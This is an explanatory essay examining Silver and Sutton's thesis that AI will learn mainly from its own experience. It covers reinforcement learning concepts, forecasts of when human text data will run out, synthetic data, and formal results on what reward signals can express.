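# The Era of Experience: Whether Future AI Will Learn Mainly from Its Own Interaction

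## What Silver and Sutton claim

Most of today's artificial intelligence (AI) systems learned what they know from people. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of human writing, a stage called pretraining. People then show it examples of good answers or pick the better of two answers, and further training steers the model towards answers like those. In April 2025 the computer scientists David Silver and Richard Sutton argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that this source of progress is close to its limit. They wrote that the next generation of systems will reach superhuman ability by learning mostly from experience, meaning data that a system generates by acting in an environment and observing what follows.

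The essay is eight pages long without its references, and Silver and Sutton wrote it as a chapter for an MIT Press book, *Designing an Intelligence*. In it they argue from the history of the field and make a forecast, but report no new experiments. They are not neutral about that history, since both built their careers on reinforcement learning, the branch of AI they want back at the centre. Sutton, a professor at the University of Alberta, co-wrote the standard textbook on the subject, according to *Learning from experience*, a profile by Amii, the Canadian institute he advises. He also shared the 2024 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Silver, his former student, led reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind and worked on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, programs that beat the best human players of the board game Go.

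### Reinforcement learning, by way of a health assistant

Reinforcement learning (RL) is learning by trial and error to obtain more of a numerical reward. Silver and Sutton's recurring example is a health assistant connected to a user's wearable devices. The program is the *agent*. An *action* is anything it can do, such as recommending a gym or a health podcast. An *observation* is information it receives, such as last night's sleep, this morning's resting heart rate, or the user's reply. The *reward* is a single number that measures how well things are going, in this case some combination of heart rate, sleep and activity. The *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action based on what it has observed so far. Learning means changing the policy so that it collects more reward over time.

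How much time makes a difference. The agent's target is a sum of future rewards, usually with later ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after that, and γ (gamma) a number a little below 1. Suppose, with invented figures, that the gym leaves the user sore and sleepless for a week (a reward of −1) and then brings 0.5 every week after that, while the podcast brings 0.3 every week from the start. An agent that looks one week ahead recommends the podcast. With γ = 0.9 the gym's sum comes to −1 + 0.45 + 0.405 + … = 3.5 and the podcast's to 3.0, so an agent that looks further ahead recommends the gym.

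The agent has to estimate these sums. Its estimate is the *value function*, which gives the total reward to expect from each situation onward under the present policy. Temporal difference learning, which Sutton published in 1988, lets the agent improve the estimate without waiting years for the outcome. Suppose the agent values recommending the gym at 3.0 and the situation of a user one week into a gym routine at 5. It recommends the gym, receives −1, and arrives in that situation. Recommending the gym now looks worth −1 + 0.9 × 5 = 3.5, so the agent raises its estimate part of the way, perhaps to 3.05. It learns this only if it recommends the gym, so it must sometimes take an action that looks second best, which RL researchers call exploration.

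The last term, the *world model*, is what the agent has learned that lets it predict the consequences of its actions. The agent can plan by using this model to predict the results of the gym and the podcast, then choosing the better one. In chess, the rules are a perfect model. No such rules exist for one person's sleep, so a health assistant would have to learn its model from how the user's body responds.

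### Simulation, human data, experience

Silver and Sutton divide the recent history of AI into three eras. Their chart of these eras, which they label a sketch, shows the share of the field's effort and computation that goes into RL. In the era of simulation, RL agents practised in simulators, programs that stand in for the real environment and let an agent restart at will. The agents matched or beat people at backgammon, Go, chess, poker, Atari games and StarCraft II. Each of these is a closed problem with an exact reward, such as a win or a loss. The agents never progressed to open-ended problems, where nobody has specified an exact reward.

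Language models became general by learning from human text, which contains examples of nearly every task that people do with words, so one model can write a poem and summarise a contract. Reinforcement learning (RL) was still used in a reduced form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward comes from people's preferences between answers. Silver and Sutton point out that this made much of the older RL machinery unnecessary. Human raters replaced estimated values, prior knowledge from text replaced much exploration, and reasoning in human terms lessened the need for a world model. In their view, the field gained breadth but lost an agent's ability to discover things for itself. Their example of that ability is AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself and found strategies in chess and Go that changed how people play.

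Silver and Sutton expect the era of human data to end partly because most of the high-quality data that could still improve a strong system has been used in training or soon will be. They add that progress from learning on human examples alone is "demonstrably slowing", but cite no measurement. They also argue that human text doesn't contain theorems nobody has proved or technologies nobody has invented, which would be a limit even if the supply of text were endless. That is true, but a model might still combine known facts into something people had overlooked, so how much this limits learning from human data is an empirical question. Silver and Sutton don't think a fixed recipe for producing artificial training data would help for long, because a strong enough agent would outgrow it. They want data that improves as the agent does, and they think an agent's own interaction provides it, since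 a stronger player produces harder games to learn from.

Their main evidence that the change has begun is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that writes mathematical proofs in a formal language that a computer can check. It started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by working with the proof checker. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They also cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose researchers reported that a language model developed advanced problem-solving strategies when they rewarded it for results without teaching it the method. Both systems could check their answers, so their settings were more like Go than like the work of a health assistant.

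### The four features

Silver and Sutton argue that the era of experience will differ from the present one in more than the quantity of data. The difference is easiest to see by comparing the health assistant with a chatbot that learned to answer health questions from text and from doctors' comparisons of its answers. For example, a user might tell both that she is always tired.

The chatbot's conversation ends after it replies, and Silver and Sutton write that typically little or nothing carries over to the next one. The assistant operates in what they call a stream, one long sequence of actions and observations, so it can draw on months of data about the user's sleep, activity and diet. The two systems also have different goals. Training scored the chatbot on single answers, so it aims to give a good answer now and cannot measure what happens to the user afterwards. The assistant can aim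 for her to be healthy next spring, and can accept a bad week at the start to achieve that, as in the sum above.

The chatbot and the assistant also differ in what they can do and perceive. The chatbot receives and returns text. Silver and Sutton call this channel human-privileged because animals have no equivalent and deal with one another through the same senses and muscles they use for everything else. The assistant reads data directly from the wearables, including things the user has not noticed or would not think to mention. Agents of the new kind would also run code, call other programs, operate a computer through its screen and mouse, or move a robotic arm in a laboratory. Such an assistant could presumably book a gym session as well as recommend one. Silver and Sutton cite the first prototypes of computer-operating agents, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released in 2024 and early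 2025, as a sign of the transition.

The two systems differ most in their reward. A doctor who rates the chatbot's advice judges it before anyone has followed it. Silver and Sutton call this human prejudgement, and they argue that it limits the system, which cannot discover a treatment that works if the rater thinks little of it. The assistant's reward is grounded, meaning that it comes from what happened, as measured by resting heart rate, hours of sleep and activity. Silver and Sutton also accept a user's own reports as grounded, such as how tired she was after exercise or how bad a headache was. The distinction depends on when the judgement is made, so a rating from someone who has eaten a cake is grounded, while an expert's rating of the recipe is not.

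A chatbot that works through a problem step by step does so in human language, and is trained to resemble human reasoning or to reach answers that experts consider correct. Silver and Sutton doubt that human language is the best medium for thought, but they worry more that an agent trained on human thought will inherit its errors. An agent that had learned from human thought 5,000 years ago would have reasoned about physics in terms of spirits, and one from 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each of these views by making hypotheses and testing them. The assistant would therefore plan with a world model. Before recommending the gym or the podcast, it would predict how each would change the user's heart rate and sleep and what she would say next, then pick the better option. It would correct the model when its predictions failed. The agent may also use a language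 model's reasoning as part of its planning.

No such assistant existed when Silver and Sutton wrote, and one would learn slowly. AlphaProof could attempt proofs as fast as its computers allowed, while a user who tries one recommendation a week produces fifty-two results a year, some of them affected by holidays, illness or bad news. An assistant that pooled results from thousands of users would have more data, but it would no longer be learning from the single personal stream they describe. Silver and Sutton do mention that physical experience is slow, but as a possible "natural brake" on AI systems that improve themselves, citing drug trials. If that brake works, it would also slow the progress that the essay forecasts.

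Silver and Sutton acknowledge that agents pursuing long-term goals on their own give people fewer chances to intervene and may put people out of work, and that reasoning that moves away from human modes of thought may be harder to interpret. But they say an agent could also notice when it is causing concern or distress and change its behaviour.

### How much is "predominantly"?

The abstract describes agents "learning predominantly from experience", but Silver and Sutton give no percentage. They write that experience will become "the dominant medium of improvement" and will ultimately dwarf the human data used today, so their claim is about where the gains come from and about relative amounts, and it does not exclude human data. They count AlphaProof as a success for experience even though it started from human proofs. They also expect a small amount of human feedback to guide a large amount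 of autonomous learning.

In a footnote, Silver and Sutton acknowledge that experience and human data are not exact opposites. They give the example of a dog, which learns entirely from experience, though human interaction is part of that experience. The dog learns a lot about people without books or labelled examples, because people are in its world and control the food. An agent could likewise learn only from experience and still learn a great deal from and about people. The phrase "learns from experience" would then describe how the data came about without specifying its subject.

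The footnote also makes ordinary cases hard to classify. Silver and Sutton list "likes" as a grounded signal, alongside error rates, exam results and carbon dioxide levels. A thumbs-up on a chatbot's answer is a like. It fits their definition of a grounded reward because it comes from the environment after the agent has acted, but it also fits their definition of prejudgement because the user generally clicks before trying the advice. Whether companies that train on such clicks have entered the era of experience therefore depends on which definition one applies.

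Another footnote defines learning just as broadly. An algorithm counts as RL if it adapts its behaviour by trial and error through any means, whether by changing its weights (the numbers in a neural network that training sets) or by adjusting to feedback in the text that the model has in front of it. Sutton has since taken a narrower view. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, an interviewer suggested that chatbots already learn, because they keep memories of their users and adapt within a conversation. Sutton disagreed because their weights never change. Some deployed systems qualify as experiential learners under the footnote's definition, but almost none do under Sutton's 2026 view.

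### From "The Bitter Lesson" to two companies

The essay extends an argument that Sutton made in "The Bitter Lesson" (2019), a widely quoted essay on AI research. Looking back over decades of work, he concluded that building human knowledge into a system helps in the short term, but that "the only thing that matters in the long run is the leveraging of computation". He argued that methods that improve with more computing power, chiefly search and learning, overtake those that experts craft by hand. Sutton told the Sequoia interviewers that the idea came largely from having lived through symbolic AI, the earlier attempt to write human knowledge down as rules, and that he felt vindicated when AlphaZero succeeded without human games.

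Language models sit awkwardly with the lesson, and Sutton has said so. They are a positive example, because their makers poured computation into a general learning method, and a negative one, because the method feeds on a finite stock of human text that eventually holds it back. The 2025 essay takes up that second half. If computation is what counts, computation needs something inexhaustible to work on, and Silver and Sutton propose the agent's own interaction with the world. (In between, in 2021, they had argued with two colleagues in a paper called "Reward is enough" that maximising a single reward might suffice to produce general intelligence.)

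Silver and Sutton have since staked their careers on different versions of the thesis. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Silver had left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. In April the company raised $1.1 billion in a seed round, a start-up's first substantial investment, at a valuation of about $5 billion. A later report in Fortune (2026) calls it the largest seed investment ever in Europe. The company had no established commercial product, according to Exame's *Quem é David Silver* (2026), which also reports that Silver wrote on the company's blog that this was his life's work and that whatever he earns from it will go to charity. Sovereign AI (2026), a British government fund, also invested. In June the company chose Google Cloud for its computing, with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, according to Stanciuc's *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet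 on Google Cloud* (2026).

Silver has described the aim of his startup, Ineffable Intelligence, as an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge", according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by one of the investors, describes it more specifically as a "superlearner" that gets no pretraining and imitates nobody. This goes well beyond learning "predominantly" from experience, because the agent would also do without the hundred thousand human proofs that AlphaProof started with.

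Sutton had worked since 2023 at Keen Technologies, the company of the game programmer John Carmack. In July 2026 he left with his former student Khurram Javed to found Oak Lab, which is in Toronto, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. The name matches a design Sutton presented in a 2025 talk, *The Oak Architecture*, in which every component keeps learning for as long as the agent runs, each weight has its own learning speed, which the agent also learns, and the agent keeps forming new abstractions to plan with. Oak Lab's algorithms learn from a stream one step at a time without storing or replaying data, according to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*. The distant goal is an agent with a trillion parameters (weights) that learns and plans on 20 watts, about what a human brain uses. Javed concedes that today's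 memory chips would need more than 20 watts just to hold the parameters.

In the lab's first research post, which The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* summarises, Sutton and Javed argue that the standard training method attributes each error to all the weights and so learns noise along with the pattern. Their alternative credits only the signals that predict something, and it did better in their own tests. A network that updates on one new example at a time also damages what it knew before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Sutton calls this "totally curable" and hopes to show that it is within a couple of years. He is far more open to using human data than Silver's company, Ineffable, is. Prior knowledge and learning "should be friends", he told the Sequoia interviewers, and Javed added that pretraining is fine so long as the system goes on learning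 afterwards. They also disagree with Ineffable about where an agent should learn. Ineffable intends to build the world its agent learns in, while Sutton holds that any simulation is microscopic compared with the real world.

Sutton has since cast doubt on one claim in the essay. In 2025 he and Silver wrote that today's technology, "with appropriately chosen algorithms", was already a powerful enough foundation. When he launched Oak Lab, he called current deep learning "weak and inefficient" and said it needed fundamentally new ideas before it could serve as that foundation. The qualification about algorithms could perhaps cover those new ideas, but a reader could have taken the essay to mean that the transition needed only effort and investment, and Sutton now says it needs inventions.

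### Five claims to test

The thesis rests on five claims, any of which could fail while the others held.

1. Human data is running out. This covers both the stock of useful text and the slowdown that Silver and Sutton say is already visible. The two can come apart, since better methods might draw more from the same text.

2. Experience can replace it. An agent's own interaction has to yield abilities that imitation does not, and on more than the problems where a computer can check the answer. How much human data the agent needs to get started belongs here too.

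3. Rewards are plentiful. Silver and Sutton write that "the world abounds" with usable signals, from profit and exam results to pain. A signal that someone can measure is not yet a reward that teaches the right thing, and the claim needs the second.

4. The method leaves the simulator. The agents of the first era did not. Silver and Sutton argue that agents which can act on computers and in laboratories, together with RL methods that work on open-ended reasoning, have removed the obstacle.

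5. The rewards can be steered. A user who asks to get fitter wants more than a low heart rate, and Silver and Sutton propose that her feedback should keep adjusting the reward. They add that this offers no guarantee of perfect alignment.

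## Forecasts: is human data running out?

Silver and Sutton's first claim is that useful human data is nearly used up and that progress from it is slowing. Testing this requires separating three things: the amount of text in the world, how useful that text is to a model that has already learned a great deal, and the returns from spending more on pretraining.

### How much text there is

The best-developed estimate comes from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that collects data on AI development. Its researchers Villalobos, Ho and colleagues published a first forecast in *Will we run out of data?* (2022) and rebuilt it in 2024. They count text in tokens, the pieces of text a model reads, each equal to about 0.8 of an English word.

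"Will We Run Out of Data?" estimates that Google's index holds 250 billion web pages, though the number could be anywhere from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. The average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes, which gives roughly 440 trillion tokens. Varying each figure over its plausible range gives a median of 510 trillion, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. As a cross-check, the paper also makes an estimate from the number of internet users and how much each one posts. This gives 3,100 trillion tokens for the whole web, including the parts search engines cannot reach, and the paper treats it as an upper bound.

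Much of this text is low quality. From published filtering experiments, Villalobos and colleagues conclude that developers can use between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text without a significant loss of performance. But a model can also benefit from training on good text more than once, and they estimate this gain at three to five times the original amount. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, the summary published with the 2024 version, estimates the resulting "effective" stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

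On the demand side, the training sets of large language models grew about 2.4 times a year between 2010 and 2024, when the largest held around 10 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues average this trend with a projection from computing power. Training a model takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations (known as FLOP), where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The best use of a fixed computing budget C is about 20 tokens per parameter, so N = D/20 and C = 6D²/20, or

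D = √(20C/6).

A developer with a hundred times the computing power therefore wants ten times as much text. In the averaged projection's median estimate, the largest training set equals the whole effective stock of text in 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032.

### When the curves cross

In a simplified version of the calculation, the date depends on the stock S, the size D of today's largest training set, and the factor g by which training sets grow each year. The largest training set matches the stock after ln(S/D) / ln(g) years. With S = 300 trillion, D = 10 trillion and g = 2.4, that takes 3.4 / 0.875 = 3.9 years, or until spring 2028 counting from mid-2024. The table keeps D and g fixed and varies the treatment of quality and reuse.

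| Text counted | Effective stock (trillion tokens) | Years | Curves cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole index, read once | 510 | 4.5 | start of 2029 |
| Best 10%, read once | 51 | 1.9 | mid-2026 |
| Best 40%, read once | 204 | 3.4 | late 2027 |
| Best 10%, reuse worth 5 times | 255 | 3.7 | early 2028 |
| Best 40%, reuse worth 5 times | 1,020 | 5.3 | late 2029 |

The stocks in the table differ by a factor of twenty, but the dates differ by less than three and a half years. Because demand grows exponentially, doubling the stock delays the date by about nine and a half months, and multiplying it by ten delays it by 2.6 years. New web pages add little time. Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, told Semafor in *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast* that the data on the internet grows by about 7% a year, which would delay the 2028 date by four months.

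The growth factor matters more. Its 95% interval runs from about 1.9 to 3.0. At the low end, training would use 300 trillion tokens by the end of 2029, and at the high end by the summer of 2027. Developers can also "overtrain" a smaller model, giving it more text than the formula recommends, because small models are cheaper to run. Overtraining by a factor of five takes √5, or 2.2, times as much text and brings the date forward by about a year. At a factor of a hundred, Epoch AI projected that the stock would run out in 2025.

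### How the forecasts have held up

In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues estimated the stock of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens and wrongly forecast that developers would use it up by 2024. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens that year. The estimate of the stock rose fivefold because carefully filtered web pages can train a model better than collections of books and papers, and another two to five times because models can benefit from training on the same text more than once. In the formula above, the combined increase of ten to twenty-five times adds 2.6 to 3.7 years, which accounts for most of the forecast's move from 2024 to 2028.

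The 2024 forecast is harder to assess because the period it covers has only just begun. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), also notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of the training sets behind several of their most computing-intensive models. The known training sets reach tens of trillions of tokens. Computing power offers an indirect check. According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run was for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If all of that had gone into pretraining at the recommended ratio, the model would have been trained on about 40 trillion tokens. Epoch's curves cross at 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a hundred times more, and computing power for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, the curves would cross 2.9 years after Grok 4, again in 2028.

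Epoch AI returned to the question in September 2025 with *AI in 2030*, a report commissioned by Google DeepMind. It estimates the stock at 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens, with data sets growing slightly faster, at 2.7 times a year. It concludes that human-written public text might run out before 2030 but that data as a whole will not. The growth of human data sets may also slow as developers move computing power into reinforcement learning, which needs far less human text. If so, the date when data sets would use up the stock will move later because developers want less of the remaining text.

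### Whether the remaining text is any use

Silver and Sutton could accept all of this and still maintain that the useful text is nearly gone, since they speak only of data that can improve a strong agent. Epoch's filter doesn't measure that. Villalobos and colleagues say that no accepted measure of data quality exists, and they treat one dataset as better than another of similar size if it produces a better model. But a page that helps a weak model learn how sentences go together may teach a strong one nothing. In one of the experiments behind the filter, repeating the best tenth of a web collection helped as much as adding the rest, which suggests that little useful text may be left. In the "read once" row of the table, the best tenth was projected to run out around the middle of 2026.

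Evidence from careful data selection partly counters the concern that human data is running out. Stanford HAI reports that gains increasingly come from improving existing data sets, by removing duplicates and keeping the most informative examples, and that this often beats training on everything. Its main example is Olmo 3.1 Think, an open 32-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI, which comes close to Grok 4, with a reported 3 trillion parameters, on several benchmarks, including a high-school mathematics contest. The comparison is narrow, and it is better evidence of how much text developers had been wasting than of how long the good text will last.

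Human data is not equally useful in every subject. The essay names mathematics, coding and science as the fields where knowledge from human data is nearing a limit. Epoch AI notes that coding assistants do worse in programming languages with less public code, so data can be scarce in parts of a field that has plenty of text overall. Epoch AI expects the most valuable new human data to be hard problems whose answers a computer can check. People would then supply the problems, and the model would work out its own solutions.

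### Returns to more pretraining

In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the NeurIPS research conference that pretraining "as we know it will unquestionably end" (CEOInterviews, *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training*). He said that computing power keeps growing but data doesn't, because there is only one internet. He called data the fossil fuel of AI and said the field had reached "peak data". According to Low (2024), he also thought that existing data could take AI further. The Decoder points out that files, unlike oil, can be copied, and suggests that he meant the limited knowledge a model can extract from them. Sutskever's remarks carry weight because of the models he has helped to build, but they concern the supply of data, and he gave no measurement of how much additional pretraining improves a model.

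Pretraining did slow down afterwards. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, used less pretraining compute than its predecessor, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* The article gives two reasons, neither of which is a lack of text. First, chips were scarce. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, so a run a hundred times larger would need some 800,000 of the newer H100s for months. Epoch put OpenAI's whole stock at around 500,000 at the start of 2025. Second, researchers had found more efficient ways to turn computing power into performance. On this account, developers paused because other uses of their chips improved performance more, so the returns to pretraining may not have fallen.

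To see whether larger models would keep improving once the text ran out, Epoch AI modelled a developer limited to 300 trillion tokens that keeps enlarging its model. Performance improves for a while, then levels off at what about a hundred times more computing power would have achieved with unlimited text. The forum comment *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* expects the known relationship between scale and performance to hold for another 100 to 400 times the computing power of today's best deployed models, which developers would reach between 2029 and 2031. By the square-root rule, a training run of that size would need ten to twenty times as much text as Grok 4's 40 trillion tokens. That is 400 trillion to 800 trillion tokens, more than Epoch's central estimate of the stock.

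So the premise that progress is "demonstrably slowing" is the weaker of the two. Developers did slow the growth of their pretraining runs, and Epoch AI concedes in its 2025 report that scaling is getting harder, though it denies that scaling has hit a wall. But demonstrating a slowdown would require showing that a large model gained less from extra human data than the earlier trend predicted, and the companies able to run that test don't publish the numbers. Silver and Sutton also refer specifically to progress "driven solely by supervised learning from human data". The strongest systems now combine such learning with reinforcement learning, so it is hard to infer the progress of either part from their overall improvement.

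### Private data, pictures and video

OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds networks for sharing private data, disputes that AI is running out of data. Its *No, AI hasn't run out of data* estimates that AI has so far used less than 0.01% of all data. The rest, more than 180 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a trillion gigabytes), is held mostly by companies, governments and individuals. OpenMined has an obvious interest in this conclusion, and the estimate counts bytes without considering how much of that material would teach a language model anything. Its better argument is that hospital records and laboratory results contain facts that the public web lacks.

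Villalobos and colleagues looked at private text more soberly. Social media platforms and messaging apps each hold on the order of a thousand trillion tokens, and adding both to the web would delay the crossing by about a year and a half. They doubt that developers will get even this much, because using private messages would gravely violate their writers' privacy, the quality is probably poor, and rival companies own the pieces. Licensing is more practical. The New York Times agreed in May 2025 to let Amazon train on its content, and Stanford HAI lists similar moves by Meta and drug companies. (Paying people to write would be slower still: ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.)

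Epoch has become more optimistic about images and video as training data. In 2024 its researchers estimated that there were 300 trillion tokens of images and 1,350 trillion of video, and judged that too little to prevent a bottleneck. A year later it wrote that such data might increase the public stock tenfold or more and sustain pretraining until 2030. Both estimates depend on a convention for how many tokens to count per image. The extra data would also help only if training on video improves models at the tasks people pay for. Epoch calls that uncertain, since models answer questions about images less well than questions about text.

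### Synthetic data

Models can also write their own training text, and volume is no obstacle. OpenAI's systems were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. Some AI-written text also enters training sets unintentionally. Stanford HAI cites research by the firm Graphite that found AI has produced more than half of newly published online content since January 2025, so the web can keep growing with little new human text.

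The main problem with synthetic text is quality. A model trained repeatedly on text generated by models can lose the variety of the original human text. Keeping real data in the mix prevents this, but after reviewing the research for three years running, Stanford HAI still finds no definitive evidence that synthetic text can make up for exhausted human text in pretraining. Mixing real and synthetic text can speed up training by five to ten times at scale, but the finished model is no better than one trained on real data. Purely synthetic training has worked for small models and narrow tasks such as writing code. Synthetic data gives better results after pretraining, when developers use it to improve reasoning or teach a model to follow instructions.

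These results fit the essay's unargued claim that a strong agent soon outgrows any fixed method of producing such data. A fixed model with fixed instructions can only recombine what it has learned. Epoch AI also worries that a language model's output reflects the patterns it was trained on, and that important abilities may lie outside them, but adds that developers need not rely on the model alone. In training its R1 model, DeepSeek started from an estimated few tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems with checkable answers, and the model generated trillions of tokens in attempting them. Epoch classes this as synthetic data. By Silver and Sutton's definition it is experience, since the model acted, a checker responded, and a better model would have produced better attempts. AlphaProof's hundred million proofs could also be classed as either. Much of the apparent rivalry between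 synthetic data and experience is therefore about whether anything outside the model tests its output.

Villalobos and colleagues had reached a similar position by 2024. They considered synthetic data one of the most promising ways past the bottleneck, based on results in games, mathematics and programming, but doubted whether it would work where answers are hard to verify. They added that AI will probably need to learn from interacting with the real world to surpass human knowledge of it. For answers that are harder to verify, Epoch suggests that an existing language model could act as the judge. Such a model learned its standards largely from human text and scores an answer before anyone has acted on it, so its score is indirectly a human prejudgement.

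## Theory: what a reward signal can specify and teach

A language model learns from human text both what people want and most of the skills for producing it. In the era that Silver and Sutton forecast, rewards and the rest of an agent's experience would have to supply both. A reward could specify what people want without teaching an agent how to achieve it, because a number that ranks every outcome correctly may still give the agent very little to learn from.

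### Can one number express every goal?

Silver and Sutton's confidence in rewards goes back to the *reward hypothesis*, which Sutton put forward in 2004. He proposed that everything people mean by goals and purposes "can be well thought of as maximization" of the expected total of a single number that the agent receives. The computer scientist John McCarthy defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) point out in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that if he and Sutton are both right, then anyone who solves reinforcement learning has solved AI.

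Testing the hypothesis requires defining what a goal is. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagined a designer, Alice, who can tell a learning agent, Bob, what task she has in mind only by choosing his rewards. They limited her to *Markov* rewards, the standard kind in RL, which depend on Bob's present situation and action but not on what happened earlier. They then asked whether Alice can always choose rewards that make the behaviour she finds acceptable score higher than all other behaviour, and proved that for some tasks she can't.

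Their simplest instructive example has two situations and two actions, and Alice accepts any policy that takes a different action in each. The health assistant from Silver and Sutton's essay can illustrate it. Each morning and each evening the assistant recommends either exercise or rest. The user should exercise once a day, and it doesn't matter when. Suppose the assistant knows only whether it is morning or evening. Write m₁ and m₀ for the rewards for recommending exercise and rest in the morning, and e₁ and e₀ for the same in the evening. The possible policies earn, per day:

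- exercise once: m₁ + e₀ or m₀ + e₁
- exercise twice or not at all: m₁ + e₁ or m₀ + e₀

The two totals in the top line add up to m₁ + m₀ + e₁ + e₀, and so do the two in the bottom line. The good policies therefore can't both beat the bad ones, whatever numbers Alice picks. (Discounting multiplies both evening rewards by the same factor, so it changes nothing.)

Letting the assistant remember whether the user has already exercised today solves the problem, because Alice can then reward evening exercise after a morning of rest and penalise it otherwise. According to Bowling and colleagues, Abel and others showed in a later paper that a simple procedure for expanding what the agent keeps track of also resolves the original example.

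Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies at a time, treating each set as a task, for tiny environments that mostly had four situations and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the tasks had no Markov reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also found an efficient algorithm that constructs a suitable reward whenever one exists and otherwise reports that there is none. Another result is more relevant to agents that leave the simulator. Some tasks have a suitable reward in each of several environments, but no single reward works in all of them. The designer then has to know which environment the agent will be in before writing its reward, which is hard when designing an assistant for strangers' homes.

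Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly when the hypothesis holds. They treat a goal as a preference between *histories*, meaning sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles over histories. They proved that a Markov reward can express such a preference if and only if it satisfies five axioms:

1. Completeness. For any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent. Having no view is not allowed.
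2. Transitivity. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
3. Independence. A preference for A over B survives when the same chance of C is mixed into both.
4. Continuity. If B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
5. Temporal γ-indifference. Putting the same experience in front of two possible futures multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ between 0 and 1, which depends only on that experience.

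The axioms from completeness to continuity are the ones John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used in the 1940s to define rational choice. They alone guarantee a reward if it may depend on everything that has happened so far. Temporal γ-indifference allows a reward that depends only on the latest step. The exercise task violates this axiom because the user is better off resting in the evening if she exercised that morning, and exercising if she rested. The morning's activity reverses the preference, and multiplying by a factor between 0 and 1 cannot do that.

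A better memory doesn't help with goals that violate the other axioms. People who think that justice and mercy cannot be compared reject completeness, and *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that a reward cannot encode goals with incomparable or incommensurable values. Hard limits can violate independence. Suppose, with invented figures, that the user wants to be as fit as possible while keeping her average risk of injury at or below 2%. Plan A offers 6 points of fitness at a 2% risk and plan B offers 10 points at 3%, so she chooses A. Now suppose that, whichever plan she picks, a coin toss decides whether she follows it or rests completely, with no gain in fitness and no risk. A then offers an average of 3 points at 1% and B offers 5 points at 1.5%. Both are within the limit, so she chooses B. This reversal violates independence, so no single reward can express her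 goal, although many people would consider it sensible.

### "Reward is enough"

In their 2021 paper "Reward is enough", Silver and Sutton, with Satinder Singh and Doina Precup, extended the role of reward from goals to abilities, proposing that intelligence and everything that belongs to it "can be understood as subserving the maximization of reward". They argued that a simple goal in a complex environment requires many skills. One of their examples is an agent rewarded with +1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect a great many, it would have to recognise and handle pebbles, understand how tides move them, use vehicles, persuade people to help, and eventually perhaps run a company. Because collecting the pebbles would require vision, language and social skill, nobody would need to set separate goals for them.

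*Subserving* is a loose term, and almost any behaviour maximises some reward, so this part of the claim is hard to refute. Silver and his colleagues also made a bolder conjecture, that a powerful RL agent in a rich enough environment would in practice acquire these abilities. They gave no guarantee about how much experience the agent would need.

The published response *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) disputes the assumption that reward is a single number. Silver and his colleagues had written that one number can represent a weighted mixture of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk, and they regarded methods with several rewards as solutions for special cases. But several rewards can do more than one, and *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any collection of acceptable policies, some set of Markov rewards can pick it out. In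 the exercise task, one signal could add 1 for each workout that day and have to reach at least 1, while another subtracts 1 for each workout and must not fall below −1.

Bowling and colleagues reply that this extra power comes from goals that violate at least one of their axioms. The disagreement is then about whether such goals are rational. A defender of the hypothesis can say they are not, while a critic can point to the user with her limit on injuries. In practice, a designer could replace the limit with a penalty for risk and adjust the penalty when too many users get hurt. Silver and Sutton's 2025 proposal that user feedback should keep adjusting the reward would allow this. The expressivity results therefore do little to weaken the thesis, provided that someone notices when the penalty is wrong.

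### One bit per episode

Even with a perfect reward, the agent has to learn from it. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that reinforcement learning as practised on language models amounts to "sucking supervision through a straw". In his example, a model makes a hundred attempts at a mathematics problem and three reach the right answer. Training then makes every step of those three attempts more likely, including the wrong turns the model took before recovering.

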